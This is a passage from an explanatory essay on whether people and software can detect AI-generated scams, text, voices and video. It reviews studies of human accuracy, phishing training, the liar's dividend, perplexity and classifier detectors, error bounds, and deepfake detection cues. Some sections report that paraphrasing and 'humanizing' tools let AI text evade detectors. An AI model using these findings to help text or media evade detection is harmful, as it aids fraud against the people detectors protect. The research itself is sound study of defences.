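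*Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) reports a study in which 87 people without professional experience of AI or video watched 36 short silent clips, half of them real. They judged 60% correctly. They recognised 79% of the clips in which a model had animated a still image, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had generated from a written description. They also called 36% of the real clips AI-generated, including about half of the real nature scenes.

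In March 2026, the British consumer organisation Which? tested 514 adults, representative of the UK population, on clips that were circulating on social media. Each person saw three clips from a set of two deepfakes and two genuine videos. Which? (2026) reported that 70% misclassified at least one. Random guessing would have produced a higher failure rate, 87.5%. If everyone had the same chance of judging each clip correctly, the result would correspond to an accuracy of about 67% per clip.

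A listener may need to judge both whether a voice is a real person's and whose it is. In experiments by Barrington and colleagues, which *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) summarises, listeners took a cloned voice and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. Asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time. Somoray and colleagues report that familiarity with the person imitated generally helps, though *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which students recognised the clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases.

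For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote four openings for scam calls, such as a warning from a bank, and had two synthetic voices and two paid speakers deliver each in a calm and an urgent tone. The 22 listeners correctly classified only 37.5% of the 16 recordings as human or synthetic. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which the synthetic voices reproduced because the researchers had written the "uh" and "um" into every script. A score that far below 50% suggests that these cues misled them. The particular speakers may also have contributed, since a person reading someone else's hesitations aloud can sound artificial.

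All 16 recordings were scams, however, so a listener who correctly identified a voice as human was still hearing a scam. Someone who mistook a synthetic voice for a person could also have refused to give out a bank password. Nearly all deepfake experiments share this limit, because they test only whether people can tell that something was made by a machine.

### Readers who can tell

Some people are very good at recognising machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine native English speakers to judge whether articles of up to about 1,000 words were AI-written, as half of them were, and to explain each judgement. Four of the readers rarely or never used language models for writing. They labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they could hardly tell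 the two apart. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

The other five readers regularly used language models for writing or editing. On the same articles, they detected 93% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human-written ones. They read 300 articles in all, including some that the researchers had paraphrased or "humanized" to avoid detection, and their majority vote was wrong only once. They noticed words that AI overuses, formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. Inexperienced readers looked for the wrong things, such as any unusual word or a neutral tone.

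This is good evidence that some people can see the difference. It is weaker evidence about the public, because Russell and colleagues found one excellent reader and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. Results also varied within the group, and one reader detected only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, then a new model, and none of the humanized ones. The articles came from 2024 models, and the readers had time to study a long text, unlike the recipient of a three-line email.

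Knowing that a message might come from an AI can help people recognise one as much as experience does. In one of the studies that Ramos reviewed, 21 women chatted with a partner who might be a person or an AI. Those who knew this beforehand identified the partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. The sample is tiny, but the gap fits truth-default theory, which holds that people don't look for deception until they have a reason to. However, recognising AI-written prose exposes a fraud only when the message claims to come from a person who wrote it themselves.

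### Rare attacks among honest messages

In most experiments, half of the items are fake. Attacks are much rarer in real inboxes, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in baggage X-rays. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer can raise the share people miss from 10% to 30–40%.

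Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why. They distinguished a searcher's sensitivity (the ability to tell targets from other items) from their threshold (how much evidence they want before reporting a target). When targets became rare, thresholds rose sharply but sensitivity did not reliably change.

A hypothetical reader catches 84% of frauds and wrongly doubts 16% of honest messages. After months with few attacks, the reader is just as able to tell frauds from honest messages but demands more evidence before doubting a message, so the rates fall to 60% and 4%. Out of 10,000 messages that include 100 frauds, the reader now misses 24 more frauds but wrongly doubts 1,188 fewer honest messages. This change is worthwhile unless a missed fraud does more than about 50 times as much harm as a needless doubt. The higher threshold may be sensible for everyday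 mail, but it is a mistake for requests to transfer large sums.

In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested whether email attacks are more likely to succeed when they are rare. Participants did simulated office work involving 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, and attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. The researchers call this a paradox of automation, because a filter that removes most attacks leaves people less able to catch the rest. The evidence is slight because, as the security company Kaspersky points out, the 33 participants were all students, and at the 1% rate each saw only three attacks.

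More worryingly, *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) found that rarity also made people worse at telling phishing from legitimate email. If that is right, asking readers to lower their threshold for suspicion will not restore that ability. Participants performed near chance in all three experiments and were overconfident.

Laboratory figures may not carry over to email, mainly because the feedback differs. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in threshold when searchers learned after every item whether they had been right, which constantly reminded them how rare the targets were. Email users seldom find out so quickly. In some classification tasks without feedback, people did the reverse and broadened their idea of the target as examples became scarce. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that researchers left less striking results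 unpublished.

The same research suggests a remedy. Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made searchers lower their thresholds for reporting a target, and the change lasted when targets became rare again. Employers who send their staff fake phishing emails are trying something similar.

### What training adds

The most informative test of such exercises took place at UC San Diego Health, a large medical organisation in California. Ho and colleagues analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing in 2023 that went to 19,789 employees. Anyone who clicked on the link in one of these emails had failed. The organisation had randomly divided its employees into five groups of about 3,950. In the control group, a person who clicked saw an ordinary error page. In the other four, the person saw one of these kinds of training:

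- a page of general tips;
- a general question-and-answer exercise;
- a page pointing out the warning signs in the email that the person had just fallen for;
- a question-and-answer exercise about that email.

Across all the emails, the failure rate in the trained groups averaged 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group. The difference was statistically significant, but the subject of the email affected the failure rate far more.

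| Subject of the email | Control group | The four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, compared with about 10% in the first month. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails and fell for the eighth. The vacation email also suggests that generic emails can be at least as dangerous as AI-tailored ones. Everybody received the same text, and it drew three times the click rate of the AI-tailored emails at TU Braunschweig, although the two workforces may differ in other ways.

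Employees usually spent little time on the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and 37% to 51% ended immediately, depending on the format. Employees reached the end and confirmed that they had finished in only 24% of sessions. They didn't seem to be tiring of repetition, because they were about as likely to finish a later session as their first.

The 1.7 points measure what an employer gains by running the programme. They are a much weaker measure of what an attentive person could learn, because employees who never clicked saw no training but still count towards their group's average. Employees who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later than those who received one without completing it. The exercise may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely to finish exercises. Ho and colleagues favour the first explanation,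 because people who finished the pages of tips did no better afterwards. But scrolling to the end of a page takes less commitment than answering every question, so the people who finished the exercises may have differed from those who finished the tips.

UC San Diego Health also requires all employees to take a yearly security course. Those who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who were overdue. Because everyone had to take the course, there was no untrained group for comparison, but a useful course should have made some difference in the months after it. An earlier trial with 14,000 corporate employees, which Ho and colleagues discuss, found no benefit from training delivered after a click. In a smaller follow-up, emails that only warned of consequences for failing again worked as well as the training, so the useful part may be the reminder.

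Training has worked better in experiments where people paid attention to it. Somoray and colleagues found that written tips, cash rewards and general warnings about the danger mostly failed to improve detection of deepfakes. Short courses with example videos helped, as did practice in which people were told after each attempt whether they were right. Diel and colleagues put average accuracy at 65% with aids such as this practice, help from an AI detector, or exaggeration of a fake's flaws. For phishing, *Does One Bad Phish Spoil the Whole Email Load?* (Sarno, 2020) found that embedding tips in the task improved performance. It is uncertain how long these gains last. None of the experiments in the review by Somoray and colleagues retested participants, and Ho and colleagues cite research in which the gains from security courses disappeared after one to five months.

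### The price of general suspicion

Telling people to trust less can make them catch more lies without making them better at telling lies from truths. Kim and Levine found in 2011 that suspicion raised accuracy on lies and lowered it on truths, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out. Since honest messages greatly outnumber dishonest ones, a suspicious person will make more mistakes in ordinary life than a trusting one.

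In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants watched five videos of the actor Tom Cruise after reading that at least one was a deepfake. Exactly one was, but only 21.6% of participants selected that video and no other. Among those who chose a single video, 39.3% chose the deepfake, about twice the rate expected from guessing, and the rest chose a genuine one. Somoray and colleagues describe similar results, in which warning labels led people to doubt authentic videos as well as fake ones.

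Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone whom a real recording incriminates or embarrasses can dismiss it as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. Tesla's lawyers argued that a court should not rely on recordings of Elon Musk's past statements about self-driving cars because they might be deepfakes. The lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, suggested that evidence against him might be AI-generated, but the jury convicted him.

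Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured the liar's dividend in experiments with 15,287 people, published in 2025. Participants learned of a real politician's scandal, and some then read a false statement from the politician calling the story misinformation. When participants read about the scandal in text, the denial increased support for the politician by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This effect was modest, but larger than that of silence or an apology. Denials worked less well against video. That is reassuring for now, but video's advantage depends on people continuing to trust it, and constant warnings about deepfakes reduce that trust.

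### Looking and checking

The four premises support the conclusion that most people cannot reliably tell from how a message looks or sounds whether to trust it. The experiments rarely let participants look up the sender, call anyone back or wait until the next day, so the premises do not show that people fail when they follow a checking procedure.

People can also check a message against evidence outside it. In the Which? test, the organisation's own researchers identified a deepfake advertisement for the pharmacy chain Boots mainly because it did not come from the company's verified page. Levine similarly recommends comparing what someone says with facts that anyone can look up, in *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (Anderson, 2015). After the phishing trial, the researchers recommended two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct web domain, according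 to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*. Such a password manager compares a page's address with the one it has stored, so an attacker with a perfect imitation of a bank's website does not get the password unless the user types it in by hand.

A verification procedure can still fail if the suspect supplies the evidence, as with the faked confirmation call to Fideuram's chairman or a chatbot's denial that it is a bot. The recipient has to confirm the request through a channel they already had, such as a phone number from an old contract. Most people won't do this for every email, especially if they close training pages within seconds, but a company can require it for the few messages that ask for money, passwords or a change of bank details.

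## Detecting that a text was written by a machine

Few people will confirm every message through a second channel, so organisations also want software that can judge messages as they arrive. Several companies sell origin detectors that work from the wording alone, without needing the generator to add a hidden signal (a watermark) to its output. Some of these detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model, and others learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing.

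### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model reads a text in order and gives every possible next word a probability. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word, given the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6. Perplexity converts the average surprisal back into a number of choices:

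perplexity = 2^(average surprisal)

Suppose a model gives the four words of a phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The surprisals are 1, 2, 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so the perplexity is about 2.8. This means the words were, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice between roughly three equally likely words. If the phrase instead ends with an odder word, with a probability of only 1/64, the average surprisal rises to 2.5 and the perplexity doubles to about 5.7.

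Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity because generators favour words to which they assign high probability. Human writing also mixes predictable stretches with surprising ones. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) used the early language model GPT-2 to measure surprisal, or how improbable each word is, in 200 human essays and 200 GPT-4-Turbo essays on comparable topics. The machine essays clustered at lower average surprisal, and their surprisal varied less from word to word. The commercial detector GPTZero uses both signals, the second under the name "burstiness".

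However, predictable wording can have other causes. A standard contract clause has low perplexity whether a person or a machine wrote it. Later methods therefore compare the text's probability with a reference point. DetectGPT makes slightly altered copies of a text, then uses a language model to score the original and the copies. Machine-written text is usually more probable under the model than close alternatives, so most alterations lower its probability. Alterations to human text have a less consistent effect.

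Another method, Binoculars, uses two language models. According to *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), it divides a text's perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. This adjusts for unusual subjects, which make text harder for any model to predict. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, also describe detectors that have a language model rewrite the text and then count the changes, because models change machine-written text less than human text.

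### Learning from labelled examples

Developers can train a classifier to detect machine text without specifying how it differs from human text. They give the classifier many texts labelled "human" or "AI", and training adjusts it until its answers match the labels. The commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai work this way. Pangram's developers also use "hard-negative mining", in which they find human texts that the classifier mislabels as AI and train it further on them.

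A classifier may learn quirks of its training examples that don't appear in other texts. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on 30 features, such as sentence length and the number of paragraphs. Classifiers trained on one public collection had F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, of 95 to 97 out of 100 on new texts from that collection, but 67 to 77 on a second collection.

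Formatting was part of the reason. In the second collection, the most influential feature was the number of paragraphs. The AI texts that a classifier correctly flagged had a median of one paragraph, while the human texts it correctly passed had a median of 17. This classifier wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%), yet its F1 score was about 80. F1 can be high despite such errors because it doesn't count the human texts that are correctly passed.

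Classifiers also had trouble with new generators. One missed 23% of texts by GPT-5.2, a model absent from its training data, but fewer than 1% of those by Gemini 3 Pro. Another missed 3% of the GPT-5.2 texts and 18% of the Gemini 3 Pro texts.

General-purpose language models can now detect machine-written text without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave 72 models a text and asked who had written it. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, judged the prose correctly 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2, from late 2026, did so 94% of the time. These models can also quote the passages behind their verdicts, so an accused writer can respond to specific evidence.

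### How accurate the best detectors are

The best commercial detectors do much better than the simple classifiers. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested three of them on passages of about 500 words. The 495 human passages came from 99 established authors and predated ChatGPT. Three recent models generated the AI passages, some from a short prompt and others from five sample passages by an author whose style they were told to imitate.

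| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages missed, short prompt | 0% | 1% | under 1% |
| AI passages missed, imitated style | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitations of scientific writing missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

A tool that raises no false alarms on 495 passages could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%. Desai and colleagues narrowed this range by testing 9,687 English texts known to be written by humans. Pangram flagged none of them and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Across 24 public collections, each detected 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. One member of the team works for Pangram's maker, but Epoch AI's separate test had similar results. The tools now differ more in price than in accuracy. Checking a thousand documents averaging about 750 words cost $376 with Pangram and $27 with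 OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which performed about as well.

Not every detector is this good, so a result from one is poor evidence about another. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that only Pangram could keep false alarms to 0.5% without losing accuracy. BFI's research brief on their study, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports that open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human texts.

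In the same study, all three commercial detectors were also less accurate on passages of under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the university's business school. Pangram lost the least accuracy, with error rates on short texts generally below 1%, according to The Decoder. The human texts that the simple classifiers wrongly flagged were most often 34 words long. Many phishing emails and most chat messages are short, so a detector that scores well on essays may not screen them well.

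Rewriting can make machine text either easier or harder to detect. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light paraphrasing by a small language model made ChatGPT's text easier to detect, apparently because the second model added patterns of its own. Heavier rewriting lowered one classifier's detection rate from 99.5% to 67.5%. Tools that promise to "humanize" text can lower detection rates further. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested scientific abstracts and found that Pangram and GPTZero caught fewer than 4% of AI rewrites that had been run through such tools. The near-perfect scores therefore apply to writers who don't try to hide their use of AI.

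Detectors may be recognising a style. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) concludes that commercial detectors seem to respond more to the effects of instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant, than to whether a machine wrote the text.

### The smallest possible error

Even a detector that knew everything about how people and machines write would make some errors. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives this limit on accuracy from a model in which a person produces any given text x with probability h(x) and a machine produces it with probability m(x). The model assumes that, before the detector examines a text, either source is equally likely to have produced it.

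The best rule is to choose the source that was more likely to produce x. The rule errs when the text came from the less likely source, so x contributes half of the smaller probability to the average error:

smallest error = ½ × the sum over all texts of min(h(x), m(x))

That sum is the overlap between the two lotteries. Total variation distance (TV) measures their separation, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when no text could come from both:

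TV = ½ × the sum over all texts of |h(x) − m(x)|

The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the difference between them. Each lottery's probabilities add up to 1, so the overlap is 1 − TV, which gives the limit:

smallest error = ½(1 − TV)

Suppose every message is either plain or colourful, and people write plain messages 40% of the time and machines 60%. TV is then ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The best rule attributes plain messages to machines and colourful ones to people, and it is wrong 40% of the time, as the formula predicts. No program could do better, because the message contains no other information about its source.

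Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derive a related limit on AUROC. At any threshold, the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most TV. With a TV of 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts. Adding up the highest possible detection rate across all false alarm rates gives:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

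At a TV of 0.2, the cap on AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Even a detector with perfect knowledge may fall short of this cap. In the example of plain and colourful messages, the best AUROC is 0.60.

Neither formula gives the actual distance between human and machine writing, which Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge is extremely difficult to measure for real text. They assume that more advanced models come closer to human text, which would make detection steadily harder. They support this assumption with a small artificial language and with four sizes of GPT-2, whose output came closer to human web text as the models grew.

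Later results can test that assumption, because a detector can work well only if the distance is large. If a detector catches 97% of machine texts and flags almost no human ones, as in the tests by Desai and colleagues, TV for those collections must be at least about 0.97, and the smallest possible error is no more than 1.5%. Although models have improved greatly since GPT-2, their ordinary prose is still easy to tell from human writing.

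Some of that distance may come from how researchers assembled the collections. *Humanized but Still True?* cites a finding that line breaks alone could separate human from machine text in several scientific datasets. But Epoch AI removed titles and headings from its passages, and the detectors still caught at least 99% of the AI text written from short prompts. The assumption is more plausible when an attacker deliberately imitates human writing, which is one of the cases Sadasivan and colleagues have in mind. The higher miss rates for imitated styles are consistent with a smaller distance, but they could also occur because the detectors perform worse than the limit allows.

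### What more text can add

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues accept the bound but argue that it should apply to all the text available from a source. If a social network account has posted hundreds of messages, a detector can judge them together.

In the earlier example, judging from a single message gives an error of 40%. With 25 independent messages from the same source, the best rule is to check whether most are plain, and the error falls to about 15%. With 101 messages, it falls to about 2%. The error falls because small differences between human and machine writing add up over many messages, even though the writing itself is no different.

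Chakraborty and colleagues show that for independent samples, the distance between the two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. If the distance for one sample is δ, the number needed to reach an AUROC of ε grows in proportion to:

(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

Halving the distance therefore roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. When the samples depend on one another, as sentences about the same subject do, the detector needs even more. In one experiment with a simple classifier, judging two passages from the same source instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. In another experiment, paraphrasing made detection worse, but detection still improved with longer texts.

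The reply assumes that human and machine writing still differ, that all the samples come from the same kind of source, and that the detector's estimates of how likely a human or a machine is to produce a given text are accurate enough to use that difference. Real detectors only approximate these probabilities. An attacker can also limit how much text the detector has to work with. A bot that posts all day provides plenty of evidence, but a three-line email from a new address provides almost none, and a student usually hands in one essay at a time.

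Schnell also notes that no single probability distribution describes human writing. A novelist, a lawyer and a schoolchild write differently, and machine output also changes with the model and the instructions. A detector can therefore separate typical human text from typical machine text and still fail badly on the writing of one group of people.

### The mistakes of 2023

Early detectors often mistook the writing of people who speak English as a second language for machine text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), by Weixin Liang and colleagues, tested seven widely used detectors on 91 human essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one. They made almost no mistakes on essays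 by American eighth-graders.

The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others. Someone writing in a second language may rely on common words and familiar constructions, which are easy for a language model to predict. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average share flagged as AI-written fell to 11.6%.

Using perplexity does not always bias a detector against non-native writers. Schnell describes work by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to graduate school. Their detectors combined perplexity with other features of the language, separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native writers. But Jiang and colleagues trained and tested them on the same kind of essay, whereas the seven detectors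 of 2023 were general-purpose tools.

Newer detectors have changed in ways that should help. Pangram does not use perplexity, and its developers train it specifically on the human texts it gets wrong. The very low false alarm rates of 2025 and 2026 suggest that the best tools no longer average 61% false alarms on any large group of writers, but they do not establish that the gap between native and non-native writers has closed. Epoch AI's human passages, for example, came from well-known authors, and a learner's exam essay is a harder test.

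### Texts with more than one author

The texts discussed so far each had one source, but in practice a person may draft a letter and have AI correct it, or write in their own words from an AI's outline. Perrone and Romano tested how detectors respond to such rewriting. They took 1,800 human texts, had small language models write or rewrite matching versions, and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the human originals.

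| Share flagged | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the text | 91% | 94% |
| AI wrote it, then rewrote it | 78% | 83% |
| A person wrote it, then AI rewrote it | 31% | 15% |

Fast-DetectGPT is a later version of DetectGPT. Both detectors usually caught text that AI had both written and rewritten, so rewriting alone does not explain the low figures in the last row. Traces of a human original seem to survive a machine's edits, although the two kinds of rewriting also changed the texts by different amounts.

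Pangram is more sensitive to AI editing than GPTZero. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested both detectors on abstracts from 2013 to 2015, long before ChatGPT. Neither flagged any of the originals. After light editing by AI, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%.

Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what "AI-written" means. Perrone and Romano count an unflagged AI rewrite of a human text as a miss, while the study of abstracts treats a flag on such a text as a potential false alarm, so flagging more rewrites could improve a detector's score in one study and worsen it in the other. Desai and colleagues left Pangram out of that comparison because of a similar mismatch. Some of their sources label a text as AI prose when a model has changed about 2% of the words, but Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing.

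Detectors are less reliable when they use a third label, "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on university application essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero's false alarm rate was very low for the label "AI", but rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts. Pangram's rate also rose sharply with "mixed" verdicts included.

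Good detectors also disagree more on published writing, where nobody knows for certain whether a person or a machine wrote the text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with Pangram on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human but disagreed with Pangram on only 10 of the second.

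Desai and colleagues try to separate the wording from the ideas. In a small sample of stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI-generated 98% of the time. The distinction matters for cases like the translated scam, but knowing where an idea came from does not show whether it is a plan to cheat someone.

### Why a correct verdict reveals little about deceit

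A detector's result is not enough to support an accusation. Schnell distinguishes the claim that a text resembles machine writing from the claims that AI produced it, that a particular person used AI, and that this person broke a rule. Each of the last three claims requires evidence that the text alone may not contain. GPT-5.6 Pro suggested structures for Schnell's own paper and drafted portions of it, and Schnell rewrote most sections, checked the sources and disclosed the whole process. A detector could correctly detect AI use in that paper, even though the paper deceived nobody.

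Even a detector that perfectly identifies AI-written text gets worse at finding deception as honest people use AI more. Suppose AI writes 90% of scam emails and 5% of honest ones. If every AI-written email is flagged as a scam, the detector catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 5% of honest emails, for an AUROC of about 0.93. If AI later writes 45% of honest emails, the detector wrongly flags 45% of them and its AUROC falls to about 0.73. Once honest writers use AI as often as scammers do, knowing whether AI wrote an email no longer helps identify scams.

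Honest use of AI has clearly grown in at least one kind of writing. In the study of scientific abstracts, Pangram flagged 14.9% of those published between 2023 and 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Neither flagged any from a decade earlier. Some of these flags may be mistakes, but many probably reflect researchers who had AI polish their English. Early detectors wrongly flagged non-native writers' own prose as machine-written. A filter that treated machine-written prose as suspicious would burden the same writers, even when it correctly detected that they had used AI.

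A supposed admirer who sends hundreds of affectionate messages provides enough text for Chakraborty and colleagues' argument to apply. If the sender claims to be writing personally, proof that a machine wrote all the messages would expose the lie. But workers in the scam compounds described earlier used ChatGPT to translate and polish their own drafts. Their messages are partly human and partly machine-written, as are those of an honest person who uses a translation program to court someone in a second language.

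## Detecting synthetic voices and video

A recording gives a detector far more data than text does. Five seconds of phone-quality sound contain 40,000 measurements, and five seconds of video contain about 150 pictures. Detectors search this data for traces of the process that produced it, most of them too faint for a person to notice.

In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) of the Vector Institute in Toronto argue that five assumptions behind deepfake detectors have weakened. Four are that generators leave particular traces: blending edges, frequency patterns, inconsistencies between frames, and missing biological signals. The fifth is that these traces survive compression and copying on the way to the viewer.

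### What detectors measure, and why it fades

Most early deepfakes were face swaps. The program generated a face and pasted it over the original using a mask M, which is 1 in the middle of the face and 0 outside it:

pixel = M × generated face + (1 − M) × original image

When a generated face is pasted into an original image, the pixels around its edge are a mixture of the two. If the generated skin has a brightness of 180 and the original 120, a pixel halfway across the edge has a brightness of 150. Hasan (2026) explains in *Beyond Frame-Level Accuracy* that the detector Face X-ray looks for this band of mixed pixels and does not depend on which program made the face. The method worked while fakes were composites, but diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into a picture, can generate the whole frame, leaving no blended edge to detect.

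Many detectors may depend on blending edges more than their developers realised. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) argues that leading detectors that judge single frames mostly search for these edges, because FaceForensics++, the research collection most widely used to train such detectors, is full of them. Some attacks still leave these edges. Tools that swap a face during a video call still insert it into the camera picture, and *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) lists errors at the mask's boundary among the tools' remaining flaws.

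Frequency analysis breaks an image or sound into wave patterns, from coarse to fine. Many image generators enlarge a small internal grid, which can leave a faint, regular checkerboard that photographs lack. Many speech generators end with a vocoder, a component that turns an intermediate representation into a sound wave and also leaves traces. For *AUDDT* (2025), Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues gave a widely used detector real speech that had only been passed through a vocoder. It classified as real only 2% of the recordings in one collection and 10% in another, so it had probably learned to detect vocoders.

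Newer systems combine several generators, and later editing can alter or erase the patterns those generators leave. *Stop My Dancing! Understanding, Detecting and Attributing Motion-Aware Deepfake Videos* (2026) found that diffusion greatly weakens the older patterns, but some fine detail still reveals what kind of model made a video. A detector trained on one generation of patterns may therefore fail even though the general method of looking for such patterns still works.

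When programs generated each video frame separately, faces often flickered, features drifted, and lips fell out of sync with the voice. Current video generators keep motion consistent across frames, and smoothing software removes much of the remaining inconsistency.

Some detectors look for biological signals such as blinking, gaze and pulse. Skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat, and detectors such as FakeCatcher and DeepRhythm measure this change from ordinary video. Early synthetic faces blinked unnaturally and had no coherent pulse. According to Ho, Khushu and Raza, high-resolution generators can now preserve or imitate such signals, and a live face swap also copies the movements of the person behind it. *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026) notes that many deepfake collections include no pulse measurements from the people filmed, so researchers cannot easily confirm that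 a detector was measuring a heartbeat.

Compression can erase all of these traces because it saves space by discarding fine detail. Researchers trained and tested detectors on clean files, which hid this problem, but social media platforms re-encode uploads, conferencing software compresses calls, and people share screen recordings. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* found that ordinary JPEG compression could significantly weaken image detectors.

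The current version of the Vector Institute paper draws a milder conclusion than the first. The first version, described in Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models*, called the gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance the "Generalization Illusion". The current version drops the phrase and adds that a weaker cue does not make a whole medium useless for detection. The milder conclusion fits the evidence better, since face swaps still have edges and diffusion models still leave some residue.

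### Results on material in circulation

For years, detectors scored almost perfectly on research datasets. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on material that people had come across in 2024: 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, collected from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The open-source detectors' AUROC was on average 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the datasets their developers had tested them on. The three audio detectors' average AUROC fell from nearly 1 to 0.51, barely better than guessing.

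This collection is probably harder to classify than everyday media, because people often submitted items they could not judge themselves. It may also overstate the accuracy of commercial audio detectors, because when the researchers could not trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if they heard signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on 232 images and 173 videos about politics, mostly American, that had circulated since 2018. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 images chosen to be difficult, including real photographs in which AI had altered one small area. The table shows the AUROC of the best detector of each kind.

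| Test and type of detector | Images | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues, open-source | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Chandra and colleagues, commercial | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Lin, Lin and colleagues, academic | 0.75 | not tested | 0.74 |
| Lin, Lin and colleagues, commercial | 0.96 | not tested | 0.78 |
| Deshmukh and colleagues, open-source | 0.87 | not tested | not tested |
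| Deshmukh and colleagues, commercial | 0.98 | not tested | not tested |

The tests used different material, so the rows do not measure progress over time. But in both tests that included video, commercial tools did clearly worse on video than on images. About 81.5% of the videos in the political test were fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would have been more accurate than any of the three commercial video tools. The most accurate, Incode, was right 77% of the time, and Hive's tool missed 66% of the fakes. These results date from September 2025 and cover only three tools, so newer ones may do better.

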